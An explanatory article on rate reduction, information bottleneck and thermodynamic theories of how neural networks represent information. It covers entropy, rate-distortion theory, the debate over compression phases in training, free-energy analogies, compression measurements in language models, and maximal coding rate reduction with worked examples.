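# Rate reduction and thermodynamic theories of how neural networks represent information

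## What does it mean to say that a neural network compresses its data?

Rate reduction and thermodynamic theories are mathematical accounts of how neural networks organise what they learn. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as the word "cat", by computing long lists of numbers that represent the input. Rate reduction theories describe those lists by the number of bits needed to write them down to a stated accuracy. Thermodynamic theories use temperature, entropy and free energy, concepts from physics, to describe the state in which training settles. Researchers in both fields look for a single quantity that training raises or lowers, and try to explain the rest from it. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a textbook of the rate reduction school, contrasts this deductive approach with the "largely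 inductive and trial-and-error" practice of present AI, and attributes both the hype and the fears about AI to a lack of understanding.

In these theories, compression concerns how much information about the input remains in the numbers a network computes from it, and how compactly those numbers are arranged. This differs from compressing the network itself, which engineers do by rounding or deleting some of its stored numbers to make its file smaller. A claim that a network compresses its data is definite only if it specifies what is measured, to what accuracy, and at what point in the network.

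### How a network computes and learns

One example is a network that classifies pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures. The collection has ten classes (aeroplane, cat, ship and so on) with 5,000 training pictures in each. A picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the input is a vector of 3,072 numbers. A layer of the network multiplies its input vector by a table of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies a simple fixed function to every entry, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result goes to the next layer. A layer's output vector is the network's representation of the picture at that layer, and the entries of the vector are the features. A network with twenty layers therefore has twenty successive representations of each picture, and some may be much more compact than others. The last layer produces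 ten numbers, which a standard formula converts into ten probabilities that add up to one.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's answers are. The usual choice for classification is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the training pictures. With logarithms to base 2, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.32 bits on that picture, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 3.3 bits. The loss depends only on the final probabilities, so many different arrangements of the intermediate features can give the same loss. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations via the Principle of Maximal Coding Rate*, made this the starting point of rate reduction. They objected that training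 on cross-entropy fits the labels even where they are wrong, and that it leaves the geometry of the features unclear.

To lower the loss, a computer calculates its gradient, which lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, andChanges every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Calculating the gradient over all 50,000 pictures at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random batch of perhaps a hundred pictures, takes a step, and draws another batch. The learning rate sets the length of the step. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so acts as a penalty on large weights.

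Different batches give different estimates of the gradient, so SGD with a fixed learning rate and batch size usually doesn't settle at the minimum of the loss. It keeps jittering around the minimum, and the loss levels off above its lowest value. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues, 2025) points out an important exception for networks large enough to fit every training example exactly. Some setting of their weights makes the gradient of every batch zero, so the jitter can die away if the learning rate is small enough.

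Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each token its own feature vector. Many image models do the same with small square patches of a picture. Self-attention passes information between tokens. For each token, the layer uses learned transformations of the vectors to score how relevant every token in the sequence is to it. The layer converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one, takes a weighted average of transformed token vectors, and adds the result to the token's own vector. In a model that writes text, the average includes only the token itself and earlier ones. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, alternates self-attention with layers that process each token separately. Its basic training also minimises cross-entropy, but the model predicts the next token instead of a class.

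### Entropy and mutual information

Claude Shannon introduced entropy into the theory of communication in 1948 as a measure of how many bits a message takes on average. For a variable X with a finite number of possible values,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Suppose a source emits four symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A good code gives frequent symbols shorter strings, such as 0, 10, 110 and 111, for an average length of 1.75 bits. This equals the entropy of the source, and no code that lets a receiver recover every symbol has a shorter average length. An engineer who wrongly assumed all four symbols were equally likely would use two bits for each. The average length under a code designed for assumed probabilities is the cross-entropy, here 2 bits, and it equals the entropy only when those probabilities are right. The training loss of a classifier is also a cross-entropy, with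 the network's probabilities in place of the engineer's.

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another: I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z), the entropy of X minus what remains of it once Z is known. Take four equally likely pictures, of a black cat, a white cat, a black dog and a white dog. The picture carries 2 bits. The label, cat or dog, carries 1 bit. A network might compute any of several features from the picture:

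| Feature | Bits it holds about the picture | Bits it holds about the label |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the four pictures it is | 2 | 1 |
| Species | 1 | 1 |
| Colour | 1 | 0 |
| The same value for every picture | 0 | 0 |

Species and colour each compress the picture from two bits to one, but only species helps predict the label. A feature that is the same for every picture compresses the most and is useless. Compression is therefore not valuable in itself, and every theory in this area has to pair it with another term that stops the features from collapsing. Features can also be partly informative. A detector that names the species correctly three times in four, and is wrong equally often on cats and dogs, carries about 0.19 bits of information about the label.

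### Why continuous features need a stated error

Features are real numbers, and entropy does not carry over cleanly to real numbers. The natural substitute, differential entropy, replaces the sum with an integral and the probabilities with a probability density. For a Gaussian (bell-curve) variable with variance σ², it equals ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits.

If a network has two independent Gaussian features, each with variance 1, their joint differential entropy is 4.1 bits. Shrinking the second feature's standard deviation to 0.001 lowers the entropy to −5.9 bits, which cannot be a code length. If the second feature shrinks to a constant, all the points lie on a line and the entropy is minus infinity. Buchanan and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a distribution occupies fewer dimensions than the space around it. Distributions on a line and on a plane in a hundred-dimensional space therefore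 both have an entropy of minus infinity, although the line is simpler. Differential entropy thus fails where the theory most needs a measure, because a network that compresses well would be expected to produce features of this kind. Mutual information between inputs and features has related problems.

Treating the features as a finite list of points does not help, because a list of N distinct, equally likely points has entropy log₂ N whether the points lie along a line or fill the whole space. Buchanan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin toss that chooses between e and π. The toss has an entropy of one bit, yet a machine with finite memory cannot write out either number in full. Any practical code for real numbers must therefore allow some error.

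Rate–distortion theory, also due to Shannon, puts the error into the definition. One fixes a permitted mean squared error ε² between the original and its reconstruction, and asks for the fewest bits per sample that achieve it. Formally this is the smallest mutual information between original and reconstruction among all codes, random ones included, that respect the limit. For a Gaussian variable the answer is

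R = ½ log₂(σ²/ε²),

and zero if the permitted error is as large as the variance, since the receiver can then simply guess the mean every time. With variance 1 and a squared error of 1/16, the rate is ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits. One bit more cuts the squared error to a quarter of that.

Suppose the two features described earlier are coded with a total squared error of 1/16. When both have variance 1, the best code divides the error evenly between them and uses 2.5 bits for each, or 5 bits in all. When the second feature is constant, the rate is 2 bits. When the second feature has a standard deviation of one thousandth, the rate is still almost exactly 2 bits, because ignoring that feature adds only one millionth to the squared error. The rate stays finite and, as it should be, is lower for data on or near a line than for data spread across the plane.

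The rate depends on the chosen ε and on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature adds one bit for each direction that the code already resolves, though the features hold no new information. Comparing the rates of two layers or networks therefore means little unless their scale and precision match. Yu and colleagues describe the rate–distortion function as difficult, if not impossible, to compute outside simple cases such as the Gaussian, so they instead use the coding rate, a formula suited to Gaussian and subspace-like data.

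### Free energy in physics

Physicists defined entropy before Shannon did. According to *Notes for PX284 Statistical Mechanics* (d'Ambrumenil, 2025), Boltzmann defined it in the 1870s by counting the microscopic arrangements open to a system, and Gibbs extended the definition to arrangements of unequal probability. Gibbs's formula, S = −k Σ p ln p, is the same as Shannon's except for a physical constant and the base of the logarithm. Physics also adds the quantities of energy and temperature.

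When a system is in equilibrium with large surroundings at temperature T, the probability of each state is proportional to exp(−energy/T), in units where Boltzmann's constant k is 1. This is called the Boltzmann distribution. For example, if a system has two states whose energies differ by 1, it is always in the lower state at T = 0, but spends about 2% of its time in the upper state at T = 0.25 and 27% at T = 1.

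Minimising the free energy, F = U − TS, where U is the average energy, gives the same numbers. At T = 1, a system that is always in the lower state has U = 0 and S = 0, so F = 0. An even split between the states raises the energy to 0.5 but also raises the entropy to 0.69, which gives F = −0.19. With 27% in the upper state, the energy is 0.27, the entropy is 0.58 and F is −0.31, lower than at any other split. Steane (2026), in *The main formulae in statistical thermal physics*, derives the general result that the Boltzmann distribution has the lowest F of all probability distributions over the states. This is because minimising the system's free energy maximises the total entropy of the system and its surroundings. As T approaches zero, the entropy term vanishes and F depends only on the energy.

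The result holds only for systems in equilibrium. d'Ambrumenil assumes that a system, given time, visits every state open to it, and gives glass as an exception. At low temperature, the barriers between arrangements are too high for silica that has set as glass to turn into quartz. A similar problem may arise when free energy is applied to the training of a network, because a run of SGD may explore one region of possible weights thoroughly and never reach another that fits the data just as well.

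### Features in one family, mostly weights in the other

Rate reduction is a theory of features. To apply it, one passes many inputs through a network, collects the feature vectors at some layer and counts the bits needed to describe them. The weights matter only through the features they produce.

The thermodynamic theories deal mostly with the weights. Sadrtdinov and colleagues treat the training loss as energy U, and a measure of how widely the weights spread once training at a fixed learning rate has settled as entropy S. Their temperature T rises with the learning rate. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) extends the analogy to weight decay for networks whose output stays the same when all the weights grow or shrink by the same factor. There the strength of weight decay acts as a pressure p, half the squared length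 of the weight vector acts as a volume V, and the minimized quantity is U − TS + pV, which physicists use for systems at fixed pressure. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) use "entropy" for a different quantity, one proportional to the mean squared gradient of a batch. It enters their total with a plus sign, so training tends to lower it. They also use it to draw conclusions about features, in particular about why separately trained networks come to resemble one another.

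A result about one kind of entropy does not imply a result about another. In a simple network that replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling all the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves every later feature unchanged. The weights can therefore spread over a wide range, which gives them high entropy, while the final features of each class are strongly compressed to a single point.

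### A standard, a recipe and a description

The sentence "neural networks learn by compression" can express three different claims, and writers in this field pass between them easily.

Saying that a neural network compresses its data may be a way to set a standard for good representations. Yu and colleagues ask that features of different classes be uncorrelated and lie in different subspaces, that features of the same class lie together in a low-dimensional subspace, and that each subspace be as large as the separation between classes allows. This standard can be sound even if no existing network meets it. It is supported by evidence that features closer to it are more useful. For example, Yu and colleagues reported that a network trained directly on their objective classified pictures more reliably than one trained with cross-entropy when some of the training labels were wrong.

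The claim may also be a recipe for building a network. The designer chooses a quantity to maximise and an algorithm that increases it step by step, then makes each step a layer. Buchanan and colleagues present this procedure, called unrolling, as a way to reach simpler and more efficient designs than those found by trial and error. The practical test is whether the resulting network performs as well as other networks given the same resources. Even if it does, training changes the weights, so each layer may no longer carry out the step it was designed for.

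The sentence may instead describe what ordinary networks do, including those trained on cross-entropy by people who weren't thinking about the theory. The claims of Sadrtdinov and colleagues and of Ziyin and colleagues are descriptive in this sense. Buchanan and colleagues move towards a descriptive claim when they write that existing designs, including transformers, can be "mathematically interpreted" as unrolled optimisation. But this interpretation concerns the form of a design, and finding out whether a particular trained transformer behaves accordingly requires measuring networks that nobody built or trained to confirm the theory.

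Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. If researchers train a network to maximise rate reduction and then find that its rate reduction is high, they have learned that the optimiser works but nothing about networks trained in the usual way. If an ordinary network scores badly, the standard may be mistaken or the network may be worse than it could be. A safety assessment of a model already in use depends mainly on the descriptive claim, because the assessors have to deal with the features and weights that training produced.

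## Does learning consist of discarding what does not help prediction?

Species, in the earlier example of the black and white cats and dogs, is a feature that compresses the picture without losing the label. In 1999 Naftali Tishby and his co-workers turned the search for such features into a general objective, the information bottleneck. It treats the features Z as a function of the input X, possibly with some randomness, and looks for the Z that maximises

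I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z),

where Y is the label. Each bit about the label adds one to the total and each bit about the input subtracts β, so β is the price of a bit about the input, measured in bits about the label. Many papers, including Tishby's own, instead minimise I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), and their β is the reciprocal of the one here.

For those four pictures, species scores 1 − β, the identity of the picture 1 − 2β, and colour −β. Species scores highest at every β between 0 and 1, and above 1 a constant feature, which scores 0, beats all three. The choice of β matters more when the input doesn't determine the label. Suppose people call one picture a cat every time, another 60% of the time, a third 40% of the time and the last never. Telling all four apart takes 2 bits and gives 0.515 bits about the label. Merging the two doubtful pictures takes 1.5 bits and gives 0.5. At β = 0.01 keeping all four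 apart scores highest, at β = 0.1 merging the doubtful pair does, and at β = 0.5 no grouping scores above 0.

The information plane is a graph with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y) on the vertical axis. Features computed from the input cannot hold more bits about the label than about the input, and further processing cannot add any. The best features for each β trace a curve, the information bottleneck bound, and no features lie above it. The bottleneck is open to dispute as a standard for good features. Yu and colleagues, for example, object to minimal features because they want each class to keep its internal variety. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that the bottleneck also describes what deep networks do, layer by layer, a claim that can be tested by measurement.

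### Fitting first, compressing later

The best-known measurements came from very small networks. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) used 12-bit inputs, so they could calculate with the whole distribution of 4,096 possible inputs. A symmetric rule with a little randomness divided the inputs into two classes of about equal size. The networks had up to seven fully connected layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2. Almost every unit applied tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's output fell into. They repeated the experiment with 50 random starting points and training samples.

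During the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, their measured information about the input fell, although no term in the loss rewarded this. The layers ended close to the information bottleneck bound. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression was largely why the network did not overfit, that is, do well on its training examples but badly on new ones. But when they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed much of the information about the label, which complicates their explanation.

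Their explanation resembled a thermodynamic argument. Around epoch 350, the average gradient became much smaller than its fluctuations from batch to batch. They argued that the weights then wander almost at random among settings with a low training error, and settle into the highest-entropy distribution that the error allows. This maximises the uncertainty about the input given the features, and so minimises I(X;Z). They also used the argument to explain why depth helps. If the time needed to remove information by random wandering grows exponentially with the number of bits removed, several layers that each remove a few bits finish much sooner than one layer that removes them all. In their experiments, a network with one hidden layer had not reached a good level of information about the label after 10,000 epochs, while one with six hidden layers reached it within 400.

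Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but examined only the gradients there. They put off measuring information in large networks until better estimators were available.

### What the bins recorded

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019; conference version 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the two phases with the original code. They then replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. In the ReLU layers, information about the input rose during training and did not fall again. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, using a different estimator.

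Saxe and colleagues showed why with a network that has a single hidden unit. The unit receives a Gaussian input x with variance 1 and computes tanh(wx) for a weight w. At w = 1 the outputs spread almost evenly over the 30 bins, so the measured information is about 4.9 bits, close to the maximum for 30 bins. At w = 100 almost every output is close to −1 or 1 and falls in the first or last bin, so the measured information is only about 1.1 bits. Weights tend to grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls. A ReLU unit outputs zero for half of the inputs, but its positive outputs have no upper limit, so they spread over more bins of a fixed width as w grows.

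The true mutual information doesn't fall in either phase of the tanh experiment. Anyone who knows tanh(100x) to unlimited precision can recover x exactly, even when the value is very close to 1. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) show that in a deterministic network with an always-increasing activation function such as tanh, I(X;Z) is infinite if the inputs vary continuously. If the inputs come from a finite list, different inputs have different features for almost all weights, so I(X;Z) equals the entropy of the input throughout training. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, that is 12 bits. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the measured curves approached this constant.

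A bin therefore acts like noise, because it hides differences smaller than its width. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had themselves written that information measures need some noise to reflect how complex a function is. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a review, distinguishes noise that is part of a network's operation from noise that belongs only to the measurement, where the researcher chooses the amount. Saxe and colleagues described linear networks that compute the same outputs, and so do equally well on new data, yet hold different amounts of information about the input once the researcher adds noise to their features.

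Goldfeld and colleagues avoided this arbitrariness by adding a small amount of random noise to the output of every hidden unit during both training and measurement. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.1 left the number of validation errors at about 50, the same as without noise, while 0.5 raised it to about 2,200. With small noise, I(X;Z) is finite, depends on the weights, and describes a network close to those in ordinary use.

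Goldfeld and colleagues could then see that compression came from clustering. In their simplest example, one noisy tanh unit receives the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3, and must separate 3 from the others. The four outputs start together and move apart as the weight grows, so information rises. Then the three outputs that share a label converge near −1, and information drops each time one of them becomes indistinguishable from its neighbours. In the noisy version of the 12-bit experiment, information also fell when the features of inputs from the same class formed tight clusters, and the entropy of the binned features followed the same course. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had seen a real geometric change in deterministic networks, in which the points moved closer together without any loss of information.

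Clustering is close to what rate–distortion theory measures, because describing tight clusters to within a stated error takes few bits, even when the points in a cluster remain distinct. The "compression" reported in 2017 is therefore easier to defend as a fall in the number of bits needed at a fixed precision than as a fall in mutual information. Binning can still miss this compression. In an MNIST network, Goldfeld and colleagues found that two bins per unit were enough to tell almost all the images apart in every layer, so the entropy of whole layers hardly changed, although the distances between features and the entropies of single units showed clustering.

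### Noise, generalisation and the replies

If random motion in training causes compression, removing the randomness should remove the compression. Saxe and colleagues computed the gradient over the full training set at every step, so nothing was random after initialization, but tanh networks still compressed. The gradient fluctuations also overtook the average gradient in networks that never compressed. The original argument also has a gap, because the entropy of the weight distribution describes how much the weights vary between training runs, while I(X;Z) describes how well the features identify an input in one trained network. A wide spread of possible weights does not imply that any one of those networks discards information about its input.

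Compression also proved neither necessary nor sufficient for generalising to new data, at least as two groups measured it. Saxe and colleagues found that tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while overfitting, whereas some linear networks generalised well without compressing. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a tanh network that compressed and reached 97% accuracy on test data, but its test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200. When they added a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to rotations, almost all the compression disappeared, test accuracy was 98% and the test loss did not rise.

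Networks do discard information when a task requires it. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the correct answer. The network's information about the other 70 rose at first and then fell, but its total information about the input, I(X;Z), never went through a compression phase. The fall happened while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs. Measuring only I(X;Z) can therefore miss the selective forgetting that the bottleneck principle is about.

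Researchers continued to make the original claim after these tests. The 2018 version of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's paper, which *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reprints, still describes the two phases in its abstract, and Tishby (2018) still listed convergence to the bottleneck bound among the main results in a tutorial that September. The critics also disagreed with each other. Goldfeld and colleagues built a small network that compresses with leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, and they saw compression in a noisy network with no activation function, so saturation is only one of several causes of clustering. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both phases in a ReLU network on MNIST, using an estimator that fits an approximate probability distribution. A compression phase can occur with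 many activation functions, but whether one appears depends on the network, the training and the noise assumed in the estimate, so the evidence does not support two phases as a general law of deep learning.

### Trade-offs as thermodynamics

The bottleneck objective resembles a free energy: it combines two quantities that pull in different directions, and a weight sets their relative importance. Alemi and Fischer (2018), in *TherML*, worked out this resemblance as a formal analogy. Their networks are random by design. For each input the network computes a probability distribution and draws the features from it, so the information can be finite. It is still too hard to calculate exactly, and Alemi and Fischer replace it with bounds that use simpler, approximate distributions. They describe a trained model by four numbers:

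| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Rate, R | Bits that the features carry about an input, relative to a reference distribution |
| Classification error, C | Uncertainty about the label that remains once the features are known |
| Distortion, D | Uncertainty about the input that remains once the features are known |
| Entropy, S | Information about the training data in the weights, relative to a distribution chosen beforehand |

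Lower is better for each, but the four cannot all be low at once, since their sum has a floor that depends on the data. For any attainable C, D and S there is a lowest possible R, and these lowest values form a surface. Minimising

R + γC + δD + σS

finds a point on it. The weights γ, δ and σ are the slopes of the surface there, and work as exchange rates. If γ = 10, for instance, lowering the classification error by 0.01 bits while D and S stay fixed costs about 0.1 bits of rate. With δ = σ = 0 the formula becomes a practical version of the information bottleneck in which β = 1/γ. Keeping only C gives ordinary supervised training, and keeping only D gives an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. Methods that researchers had invented separately thus turn out to aim at different parts of one surface.

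In thermodynamics, quantities such as temperature and pressure are also slopes, and have definite values only in equilibrium. Alemi and Fischer treat points on the optimal surface as the equilibrium states of learning. The slope σ has the strongest claim to the name of temperature. For fixed γ and δ, the best distribution over the weights θ is

p(θ) ∝ q(θ) exp[−(R + γC + δD)/σ],

where q(θ) is the distribution chosen before training. This is a Boltzmann distribution with R + γC + δD as the energy. The S in the table has the opposite sign to physical entropy, because it grows as the weights become more concentrated relative to q. Adding σS therefore has the same effect as subtracting temperature times entropy in U − TS.

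Some of the analogy is only notation. Alemi and Fischer write a "first law", dR = −γ dC − δ dD − σ dS, and admit that its content is "fairly vacuous", since it follows from the mere existence of a smooth surface. They get more from the learning counterpart of the Maxwell relations, which in physics connect measurements that seem to have nothing to do with each other. One of them is

(∂δ/∂C) at fixed D = (∂γ/∂D) at fixed C,

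with S fixed throughout. To check it, a researcher would train models with different classification errors but the same distortion, and record how the exchange rate for distortion changes. A separate set of models would have different distortions but the same classification error, and would show how the exchange rate for classification changes. On the optimal surface the two results must agree. Disagreement would not refute the mathematics, but it would show that the trained models are not at the optimum, which is useful to know.

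The analogy also suggests where to look for phase transitions, where a small change in an exchange rate abruptly changes the features. It also yields a counterpart of the second law of thermodynamics. If training is a random process that settles into the Boltzmann distribution above, the average of the whole objective can never rise during training. Alemi and Fischer demonstrated their family of objectives on a toy model and raised scaling laws and phase transitions as possibilities. Whether ordinary SGD settles into such a distribution has to be tested separately.

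Gao and Chaudhari (2020), in *A Free-Energy Principle for Representation Learning*, apply an equilibrium surface to transfer learning. Their model has an encoder that computes the features, a classifier, and a decoder that rebuilds the input. The decoder's error measures how much the encoder and classifier have discarded. Rate, distortion and classification loss again define the surface. Gao and Chaudhari derived a process that changes the model while keeping it on this surface and its classification loss constant, much as a gas can expand at constant temperature. They used this process to adapt features from one task to another. The physics provides a path between two models, which the bottleneck objective alone does not. Gao and Chaudhari call the information-theoretic viewpoint "rather abstract", and leave the search for quantities that stay constant during learning to future work.

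Neither work settles the argument about the 2017 experiments. Both describe models built to trade these quantities off against one another, while most classifiers train on C alone. Alemi and Fischer note that training on C alone leads to deterministic features, and in that limit the information the features carry about a continuous input becomes infinite again.

### Measuring forgetting in language models

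Language models are harder to measure, because their feature vectors have thousands of entries and nobody can list all their possible inputs. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless tracks them on the information plane through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The paper argues that pretraining is lossy compression, like MP3 encoding, which leaves out sounds that people can hardly hear.

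Conklin and colleagues estimate entropy with a soft form of binning. They scale every feature vector to length one and compare it with 100 random directions. They then divide each vector among the directions in shares that add up to one, with larger shares for closer directions. Averaged over all the tokens in a sample, the shares form a probability distribution over 100 categories, and they compute its Shannon entropy. They repeat the calculation for the occurrences of one token at a time to find how much entropy remains once the token is known. The average difference between the two entropies, taken over all layers, is their estimate of I(X;Z). For I(Z;Y), they group the vectors by the token that follows. They also use groups of two, three or four tokens, but no more, because longer passages recur too rarely to give reliable averages. Most estimates use 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection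 of web text.

Conklin and colleagues mainly studied three OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, whose developers had published copies saved during training. In the two larger models, both kinds of information rose at first. Then, as the prediction loss began to level off, information about the input fell and the models moved towards the bound. The 1-billion model went through the first phase but later drifted slowly away from the bound. In the Pythia family, which trained on far less text, a smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters compressed, while a larger one with 6.9 billion was still gaining information late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that compression depends on the size of the model relative to its data. They also cite a 2025 study by Ge and colleagues, on when features emerge during pretraining, as consistent with expansion followed by compression.

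The rise and fall is fairly robust. It appeared in the 7-billion model with 50 directions instead of 100, and with two other sets of text. Since the estimator ignores the length of the vectors, their growth alone cannot produce the effect, as growing weights did in the tanh experiment. But the networks contain no noise of the kind the estimator introduces, so the argument of Goldfeld and colleagues applies here too. The measurements are best read as showing how tightly the vectors for the same token or phrase cluster in direction, compared with all vectors together. Conklin and colleagues say themselves that they do not estimate the true entropy of the features, only a quantity that allows comparisons on the same data. (They also describe the 2017 networks as trained on MNIST, although the information measurements there came from the 12-bit task.)

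Their claim that the models become "optimally compressed" is stronger than the measurements support. They could not calculate the true bottleneck bound at this scale, so they assumed it was the straight line I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z) and used the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) to measure optimality. They acknowledge that the true bound can be lower. In the example with the doubtful pictures, the best grouping at β = 0.1 has a ratio of only one third, because no feature can remove the uncertainty in the labels. The next word of a text is uncertain in the same way. A higher ratio does mean that a model keeps fewer bits about the input for each bit about the output, but a model's distance from the line does not measure how far it is from the best possible model.

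The models also discarded some information that was useful for prediction. For single tokens, information about the input fell while information about the output held up, but for groups of three or four tokens, both fell. Conklin and colleagues suspect that both fell because preceding and following text come from the same distribution, so compressing one compresses the other.

They also compared the final state of 47 openly available models with their average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The ratio correlated with the average score at 0.52. Models with less information about the input tended to score higher (a correlation of −0.38), while information about the output had no significant correlation on its own. The ratio did not predict scores on the instruction-following benchmark. A stronger predictor of the average score, at 0.76, was how much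 information the features contained about which of two answers human raters preferred. The kind of information a model keeps therefore seems to matter at least as much as how efficiently the model keeps it.

These correlations come from only six families of models, whose members share data and training methods, so they cannot show that compression causes better performance. Conklin and colleagues propose using the ratio to decide when to stop pretraining or which saved copy of a model to keep, but leave testing this to future work. Comparing copies chosen by the ratio with those chosen by prediction loss, which developers already track, would show whether the ratio adds useful information.

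## What does maximal coding rate reduction say a good representation is?

Maximal coding rate reduction (MCR²), like the information bottleneck, rewards features that separate the classes, but it also rewards variety within each class, so that a black cat and a white cat remain distinguishable. Yu and colleagues combine both aims in one quantity, the rate reduction ΔR. It is the number of bits per picture needed to describe all the features with a single code, minus the average number needed when each class has its own code.

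### Counting balls

Suppose a network turns m pictures into m feature vectors with d entries each, and let Z be the matrix whose columns are these vectors. A sender describes the vectors to a receiver with a mean squared error of at most ε² per vector. The simplest code divides this error equally among the d directions, so each gets ε²/d.

The cloud of feature vectors has d perpendicular principal axes. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the mean squares of the features along these axes, which are the eigenvalues of the matrix ZZᵀ/m. With the coding error included, the mean square along axis i is λᵢ + ε²/d. The reconstructed vectors therefore fill, roughly, an ellipsoid whose widths are proportional to √(λᵢ + ε²/d). The coding error around any one vector fills a small ball whose width is proportional to √(ε²/d). Dividing the volume of the ellipsoid by the volume of the ball gives the number of balls that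 fit:

N = √(1 + dλ₁/ε²) × … × √(1 + dλ_d/ε²).

Picking out one ball from N takes log₂ N bits. A determinant is the product of a matrix's eigenvalues, so with I as the identity matrix this can be written as

R = log₂ N = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/mε²) ZZᵀ).

This is the coding rate, which can be computed from just a finite sample of features. Yi Ma and three co-workers published the formula in 2007 as part of a method for dividing mixed data into groups.

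The coding rate is close to the exact rate–distortion function for Gaussian features that fill the space. One feature with variance 1 and a permitted squared error of 1/16 has a coding rate of 2.04 bits and an exact rate of 2 bits. The match is worse when the features occupy only part of the space. If a second feature is always zero, the exact rate is still 2 bits, but the coding rate is 2.52 bits, because the formula assigns half of the permitted error to the feature that is always zero.

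Rotating all the feature vectors together leaves the coding rate R unchanged. R therefore describes the shape of the whole set of vectors, and a high or low value does not imply that any single feature is meaningful on its own.

### From the coding rate to ΔR

Let class j contain m_j of the m pictures, with feature vectors Z_j. Coding each class separately takes an average of

R_c = Σ (m_j/m) · ½ log₂ det(I + (d/m_jε²) Z_jZ_jᵀ)

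bits per picture, and the rate reduction is ΔR = R − R_c. Raising R spreads the features as a whole over more of the space, while lowering R_c packs each class into less of it.

The simplest case has two features (d = 2), ε² = 0.5 and equal numbers of cats and dogs. If every cat has the features (1, 0) and every dog (0, 1), the mean square along each axis is ½, and the total rate is ½ log₂(3 × 3) = 1.58 bits. Within each class, one mean square is 1 and the other is 0, which gives ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits, so ΔR is 0.42 bits. The table compares this arrangement with others that also use feature vectors of length one.

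| Arrangement of the two classes | R | R_c | ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 2, at right angles | 1.58 | 1.16 | 0.42 |
| d = 2, at 60 degrees | 1.50 | 1.16 | 0.34 |
| d = 2, identical | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0 |
| d = 2, pointing in opposite directions | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0 |
| d = 4, one dimension per class | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.74 |
| d = 4, two dimensions per class | 3.17 | 2.32 | 0.85 |

Cats at (1, 0) and dogs at (−1, 0) score no better than identical features, although a classifier could separate them by checking the sign of one number. ΔR compares the lines and planes the classes lie on, and both classes lie on the same line. The table also shows that a class needs more than zero bits even when all its pictures share one feature vector, because the formula measures spread from the origin, not from the class average.

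The last two rows show that ΔR is higher when each class is more varied. When each class spreads evenly over two perpendicular directions instead of one, its own rate rises by 0.74 bits and the total rate rises by 0.85 bits, so the second dimension adds 0.11 bits to ΔR.

Like the rate itself, ΔR grows with the scale of the features. Doubling the features in the first row raises it from 0.42 to 1.13 bits, and it grows without limit as they are scaled up further. Yu and colleagues therefore either give every feature vector length one or fix the average squared length within each class at one. They see this as a reason for using batch normalisation, a common network component that rescales features during training.

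ΔR is safer to read as a score for the geometry of the features than as the amount of information they carry about the labels. Buchanan and colleagues present the principle as maximising information gain, and ΔR has the form of a mutual information. But true information about the label can't exceed the label's entropy, which is 1 bit for two equal classes, and the doubled features already have a ΔR of 1.13. The excess arises because R treats all the classes together as one Gaussian cloud, although they form separate groups that a better code could exploit.

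### The best arrangement

Yu and colleagues proved what the features look like when ΔR is as large as possible. Their theorem takes the division into classes as given, fixes the average squared length of the features in each class at one, and allows class j at most d_j dimensions. It has two further conditions:

- The feature space is large enough to hold all the classes side by side: d ≥ d₁ + … + d_k.
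- The code is precise enough: ε⁴ < (m_j/m)(d²/d_j²) for every class j.

The theorem states that, at the maximum, the features of different classes lie in perpendicular subspaces, and each class uses all d_j of its dimensions. The features of each class are spread equally over these dimensions, except that the spread may be smaller along one of them.

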